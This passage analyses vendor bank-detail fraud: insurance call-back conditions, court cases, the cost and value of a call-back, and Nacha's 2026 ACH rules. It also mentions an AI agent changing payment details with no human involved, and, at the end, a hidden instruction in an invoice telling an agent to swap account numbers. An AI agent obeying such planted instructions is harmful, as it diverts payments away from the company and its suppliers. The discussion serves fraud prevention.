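If an AI agent changes a vendor's bank details with no human involved, a company could argue that a computer caused the transfer. The insurer could answer that managers approved the invoices and that the company had authorised the agent. It is unclear which argument would win.

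Companies can buy an insurance extension for this type of fraud. Ward and Smith say its limit is usually between $25,000 and $250,000. DeField, Weeks and Moore (2026), in *What to Know About Cyber-Enabled Fraud and How Insurance Can Help*, warn that the amount a policyholder must bear before the insurer pays can exceed the limit. In their example, a cyber policy covers up to $100,000 for fraudulent transfers, but only after $1 million in covered losses. That policy would pay nothing towards a single $96,000 fraud.

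Many extensions also make the call-back a condition of paying a claim. The wording of Intact Insurance, a Canadian insurer, covers a transfer only if an employee first verified the instruction through a pre-arranged call-back or another established procedure, and the company recorded the verification. A check by an AI voice agent might not qualify, because the wording specifies an employee. *Crime Conditions*, a British policy wording, requires the policyholder to verify a supplier's new bank details with an authorised representative of the supplier. The insurer will not pay if a failure to do so is material to the claim.

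An email to the contact on file may not meet the conditions of a company's insurance. DeField and colleagues mention insurance policies that accept a separate confirming call or email, but Lowenstein Sandler's *Call Me Maybe* describes others that require a different method of communication from the one used for the request, so the company has to telephone if the request came by email. The email policy in the table of four could therefore leave a company uninsured for the frauds it misses.

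Some insurance policies set a threshold instead. PropertyCasualty360's *Fraudulent Impersonation* (2015) describes three versions of the vendor impersonation cover offered by ISO, which drafts standard wordings for American insurers. The policyholder must verify every transfer instruction, only those above a stated amount, or none. According to the Big "I", an American association of insurance agents, the cover extends only to vendors with whom the company has a written contract. Under the second version, a company that verifies only what its policy requires is exposed to fraud just below the stated amount, as it would be with a threshold of its own.

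Courts enforce these conditions. Gordon Rees' *No Coverage for Fraudulent Wire Transfer Loss* describes a case in which someone posing as a member of a California credit union asked it to change the member's phone number. Five days later, the credit union received a fax in the member's name requesting a wire of $243,678 to Hong Kong. The insurer refused to cover the loss because the credit union hadn't followed the security procedures in its policy, and the courts agreed. The fraudster impersonated a customer rather than a supplier, but began with the contact details, as in the example of the March and May letters.

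These conditions add to the value of a call-back. Suppose a policy pays all but the first $10,000 of a $96,000 loss, but only if an employee made the call. When the call-back misses a fraud, as it does one time in ten, the insurer pays $86,000. Averaged over all changes, this cover is worth *p* × (1 − *s*) × $86,000, or $21.50 per change, which alone slightly exceeds the $20 cost of the call. If the policy paid without any check, the company would risk only $10,000 of its own money per fraud, and the call-back would save it just $22.50 per change. Insurers have good reason to require the call, because a company that was covered without it would hardly benefit from making it.

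### Nacha's 2026 rules

Nacha writes the rules for ACH, the American network that carried Studco's payments. Since June 2026, every business that sends payments through ACH has had to maintain procedures reasonably intended to identify payments obtained under "false pretenses", and to review those procedures at least once a year. The largest senders had to comply from March. False pretenses include lying about one's identity or about who owns the receiving account, and Nacha names vendor impersonation as an example.

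Nacha's rules don't require call-backs. Nacha suggests controls on changes to vendors' payment information as one possible procedure. Companies can do more where the risk is higher and exempt payments with very low risk, but they can't conclude from a risk assessment that they need no monitoring at all. They don't have to monitor payments before sending them, although Nacha acknowledges that monitoring them beforehand offers the best chance of preventing fraud.

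Nacha's rules expressly leave rights and obligations under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code unchanged, so a company in Studco's position today would still bear the loss. The company might also have to explain to Nacha why it had no working procedure. It is less clear how the definition applies to AI agents. A letter that falsely names a supplier as the owner of an account seems to fit it, even if only software reads the letter. A hidden instruction for an agent to replace one account number with another does not by itself contain a claim about who owns the account, though the invoice around it may still misrepresent who sent it.
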